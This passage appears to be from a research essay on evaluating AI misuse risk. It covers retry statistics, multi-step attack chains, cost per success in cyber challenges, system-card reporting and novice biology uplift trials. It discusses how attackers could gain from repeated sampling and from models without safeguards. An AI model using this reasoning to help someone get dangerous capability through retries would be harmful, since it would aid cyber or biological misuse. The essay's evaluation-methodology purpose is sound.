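The calculation assumes that attempts on different targets fail for unrelated reasons. If all twenty targets depend on the same protection and the model can't get past it, trying all twenty is no better than trying one. Failed attempts can also have consequences. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* contrasts attackers who try many systems and lose little when they fail with those who pursue one sensitive system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders or close the route for good. For an attacker who gets only one or two tries, success over a hundred attempts is irrelevant.

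Flexible targets also weaken tests that use a proxy for the real task. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that failure on a proxy is strong evidence of safety only if nobody could do the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy. That condition fails if there is an unforeseen way to cause the same harm without the proxy skill. Gekker and colleagues similarly ask how anyone could verify that a set of tests contains enough similar challenges for failure on all of them to rule out success elsewhere. Clustered errors make this harder to verify, because a model that fails fifty tasks may succeed every time on a fifty-first.

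### Chains with one hard step

Many projects have several steps, and the step with the lowest success rate usually determines how many attempts the whole project takes. Imagine a project with four steps, on which a model succeeds in 90%, 50%, 50% and 1% of attempts. The user can check each step before starting the next. On average, the project takes

1/0.9 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.01 ≈ 105 attempts,

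and 100 of these go on the hardest step. If the model became perfect at the other three, the user would save only about two attempts. If it rose from 1% to 10% on the hardest step, the user would save 90.

A user who wants a 95% chance of getting through the hardest step has to allow for 299 attempts. Checking them all takes about five hours if a computer can check each one in a minute, but about 25 years if each check takes a month in a laboratory and the user can run only one at a time.

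The figure of 299 applies only if the success rate on this particular step is 1%, and an average of 1% over similar steps doesn't guarantee that.

Checking between steps matters too. If the user can't tell whether a step worked until the end, all four steps must succeed in the same run. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.225%, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes 1,330 complete runs.

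The hardest step for the model may not be the hardest for the user. Someone who already knows how to do the 1% step needs help only with the others, which take about five attempts in total. CSIS compares an actor's existing skills and resources to a partly built ladder, to which a model adds some of the missing rungs. Gekker and colleagues recommend focusing tests on the capabilities that hold back the attacker in question. A model with a low average score across all the steps could still do the exact step that a skilled attacker needs help with.

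Models can also do well on separate steps and still fail to connect them. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes attacks as chains of focused tasks and proposes scoring whole scenarios as well as single tasks. The December 2025 entry on GPT-5.2-Codex in Irregular's *Publications* reports strong results on well-defined technical tasks and weaker results on scenarios with several stages. A person who checks the model's work at each stage and restarts the ones that fail might do much better than the model working alone.

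AISI tests whether agents can carry out attacks from start to finish on simulated networks called cyber ranges. It reported 3 successes in 10 runs in April 2026 and 6 in 10 in May. The rise may be real, but the samples are small. If the chance of success had stayed the same, nine successes in twenty runs would still split at least this unevenly between the two months about 37% of the time.

The two results also differ less than they appear to for a user who can start again. Reaching a 95% chance of at least one success takes nine runs at a 30% success rate and four at 60%. The difference matters much more to someone who can try only once. Because these are success rates for complete attacks, even the lower one leaves little room to argue that the model is unable to complete an attack on that simulated network. Real networks may have active defenders, who could stop an attacker long before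 the ninth attempt.

### Users of one model fail together

If many people use the same model for the same task, their results aren't independent, because the model's weaknesses affect all of them. Suppose a hundred people each have a 1% chance of success. If their chances are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and it is extremely unlikely that more than a handful do. Now suppose success depends entirely on whether the model can do the task, and the evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that it can. Then there is a 99% chance that nobody succeeds and a 1% chance that all hundred do.

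The expected number of successes is one in both cases. Multiplying the number of users by the success rate gives the right average but doesn't distinguish a likely single incident from an unlikely wave of them. Shared failure makes a catastrophe less likely if one success would be enough to cause it. But it may make things worse if the authorities could handle one incident but not a hundred at once.

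Real users fall in between, since they write different prompts and have different skills. But different wording doesn't guarantee different answers, as Ding found with GPT-4.1. A population that uses several models gets more varied answers than one that uses a single model, but less varied than the number of models suggests, because different models share some errors.

Shared blind spots can also disappear for every user at once, when a developer releases a version that can do the missing step. Years without an incident, even with millions of users, would then be weak evidence about the risk in the following month, because most of the users' failures came from versions that people no longer use.

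### What cost per success leaves out

Irregular proposes reporting the expected cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. If each run costs c and succeeds with probability p, this is c/p on average. In *When Success Rates Mislead*, the company gives two examples from its own cyber challenges.

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Expected cost per success |
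|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

Almost anyone can afford the $224 cost, even though the success rate is only 1.7%. Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved. That seems right if, as the measure assumes, an attacker can retry freely and recognise success at no cost.

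The expected cost is an average, so spending it doesn't guarantee a success. At a 4.16% success rate per run, a budget of $965 pays for 24 runs and gives about a 64% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance takes 71 runs, which cost about $2,850.

The estimate may also rest on very few successes. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs in its examples, but one success in 24 runs would produce the 4.16% figure. If that was the result, the 95% interval for p runs from 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be from about $190 to $38,000.

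A more serious problem appears when evaluators combine tasks. Suppose each run costs $1 and p follows the Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution across tasks. Spread evenly over the tasks, the runs produce one success for every $10. Yet about half of the tasks would cost more than $1,000 each to solve, because their success rates are below 0.1%. The average cost of solving a randomly chosen task is

c × E[1/p],

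which is infinite for any Beta distribution with α of 1 or less. The $10 figure is correct for someone who can move on to another target after each failure. For someone who needs one particular task, it can be wrong by any amount.

Leaving out the unsolved tasks doesn't fix this. In its web security tests, Irregular reports a cost for each solved challenge, so the one that no model solved has no figure. An average of the published costs would cover only tasks that the models can do.

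Irregular treats a task with no successes as a likely limit of the model's ability, and says that evaluators should report how much they spent before giving up. A hundred failed runs at $3.81 each would cost $381 and still be compatible with a success rate of 3%, or an expected cost of $129 per success, which is less than the $224 for the challenge that Irregular counts as practically solved. So a task with no successes isn't necessarily more expensive to solve than one with a few, and reporting an upper limit on the success rate would be more informative than leaving the entry blank.

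The expected cost per success also depends on when the evaluator stops a run. On the network challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, compared with $40.18 across all runs, because failed runs continued until they reached the limit. If a $10 cap had kept all the successes, the expected cost would have been at most $240 instead of $965. A cap that is too low cuts off runs that would have succeeded, and one that is too high wastes money on runs that will fail, so UK AISI suggests calculating the cost per success at several budgets.

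Finally, the measure should include the cost of checking. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares agents that attack systems with agents that investigate attacks. The attacking agents' costs come mostly from the model's reasoning and running commands, while the investigating agents' costs also include database queries, web searches and other lookups. If each attempt needs an expert check that costs h, the expected cost per success is (c + h)/p. A $50 check after every run would raise the cost per success in Irregular's first example from $224 to about $3,200.

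### Attempts and model versions in system cards

Developers publish their safety tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. To judge what a failure reported in a card means for misuse, a reader needs to know how many attempts the developer made and which version of the model it tested.

Scores in the same system card can count attempts in different ways. *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a pass@1 of 100% on 35 capture-the-flag exercises from Cybench, a public benchmark. More attempts couldn't have improved that result. But the companion summary, *Section 2*, lists five research tasks on which the card reports the best speed-up, the average speed-up, the highest score, a pass rate and a forecasting error. A best result, unlike an average, tends to improve with more attempts, so a reader can't compare the two without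 knowing how many attempts produced the best one.

OpenAI's SRE-Bench figures for one attempt and for four attempts are more useful, because together they show how strongly the failures cluster. Few cards include costs. Irregular names two exceptions. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the average cost of a trial in one cyber test, and an update to the GPT-5.2 card gives the average cost per success on Irregular's own challenges.

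The version tested matters partly because a refusal can look like an inability. Anthropic therefore also tests "helpful-only" versions, which it trains to follow instructions without refusing. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version was far from being able to run an influence campaign by itself. The released version refused to try, so only the helpful-only result is evidence of inability. Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 also includes results from a helpful-only version in its influence campaign test.

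Versions of the same model can also fail on different tasks. According to the Claude Opus 4.6 card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic ran its dangerous-capability tests on two partly trained versions, the final version and a helpful-only version. This is sensible because later training can make some solutions rarer. The benefit depends on how the developer combines the results. If four versions each solve a different tenth of the tasks, their average score is 10%, but together they solve 40%.

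Another shortcut is to infer a new model's limits from those of a similar one. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 had not crossed certain danger thresholds partly because it was about as capable as Mythos, which had not crossed them either. Similar overall scores are weak evidence of similar performance on particular tasks, since the coding agents in an earlier section solved partly different tasks despite identical totals. The shortcut is safer if the older model was far below the threshold than if it was just below it.

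OpenAI's highest cyber scores for Astra come from a model without the safeguards of the public release, as noze points out. That version is appropriate for measuring capability, but its scores don't show what an ordinary user can obtain. Scores can also change after release even if the model doesn't. The change log of the Astra card from OpenAI (2026) records corrected scores on a health benchmark after a misconfigured test.

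A developer's danger threshold may not specify the number of attempts. In OpenAI's *path to astra*, one way for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The definition gives no success rate or budget. Whether a model that succeeds once in 500 runs meets it depends on who might use the model and how cheaply they could run it.

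### A laboratory trial with novices

The best direct evidence on uplift in physical work comes from a randomised trial in summer 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked alone, without instruction. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

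The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The uplift ratio U is therefore 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with models greatly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

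Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combined all five tasks. They estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

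The trial provides little evidence about filtering over many attempts. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, but those who succeeded typically needed between two and eight attempts, depending on the task and the group. Eight weeks of laboratory work don't allow time for hundreds of attempts. Only success over a few attempts matters in this setting, so the result doesn't apply to code that a computer can check in seconds.

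In the study's DNA assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with models asked for materials sooner than those without, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to spot a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. If so, drawing more samples would mostly have given them more wrong answers to choose from.

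The participants' results weren't fully independent, because everyone in the group with models relied on the same few models. If those models shared a mistake about the DNA task, it could have held back most of the group. The intervals reflect differences between people who use these models, but not the possibility that a model without that mistake would have helped all 77 participants.

Novices get more from models on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16. On one coding task, their average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. Novices with access often scored close to the models alone, and sometimes higher. A user who filters well should usually beat the model by a clear margin, so the close scores suggest that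 many novices were passing on what the model gave them.

Neither study puts an upper limit on what a skilled user could do. According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a test can set such a limit only if the tester is at least as dangerous as the attacker they stand in for. A novice meets this condition for other novices of similar ability, but not for a trained biologist who can quickly spot and discard bad protocols. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back.

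Experts may not get more uplift than novices, even if they filter a model's outputs better. They can do more without a model, so the same improvement in the final result is a smaller multiple of what they could already achieve. The novice trials can't show whether better filtering would raise experts' uplift more than their higher starting point would lower it.

Few developers have run such trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one trial across the seven developers it covered, an Anthropic study with groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to write a plan. A grader scored the plans against a rubric, and nobody tested whether they would work. Groups that small can reveal only very large effects.

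Researchers could measure skilled filtering by giving experts twenty model outputs for each of many harmless tasks of similar difficulty, without saying whether any are good. They would record how often the experts pick a good output when there is one. Multiplying that rate by the model's pass@20 would estimate how often an expert ends up with a good output. Comparing the two rates would also show whether better recognition or more varied samples would help the expert more.
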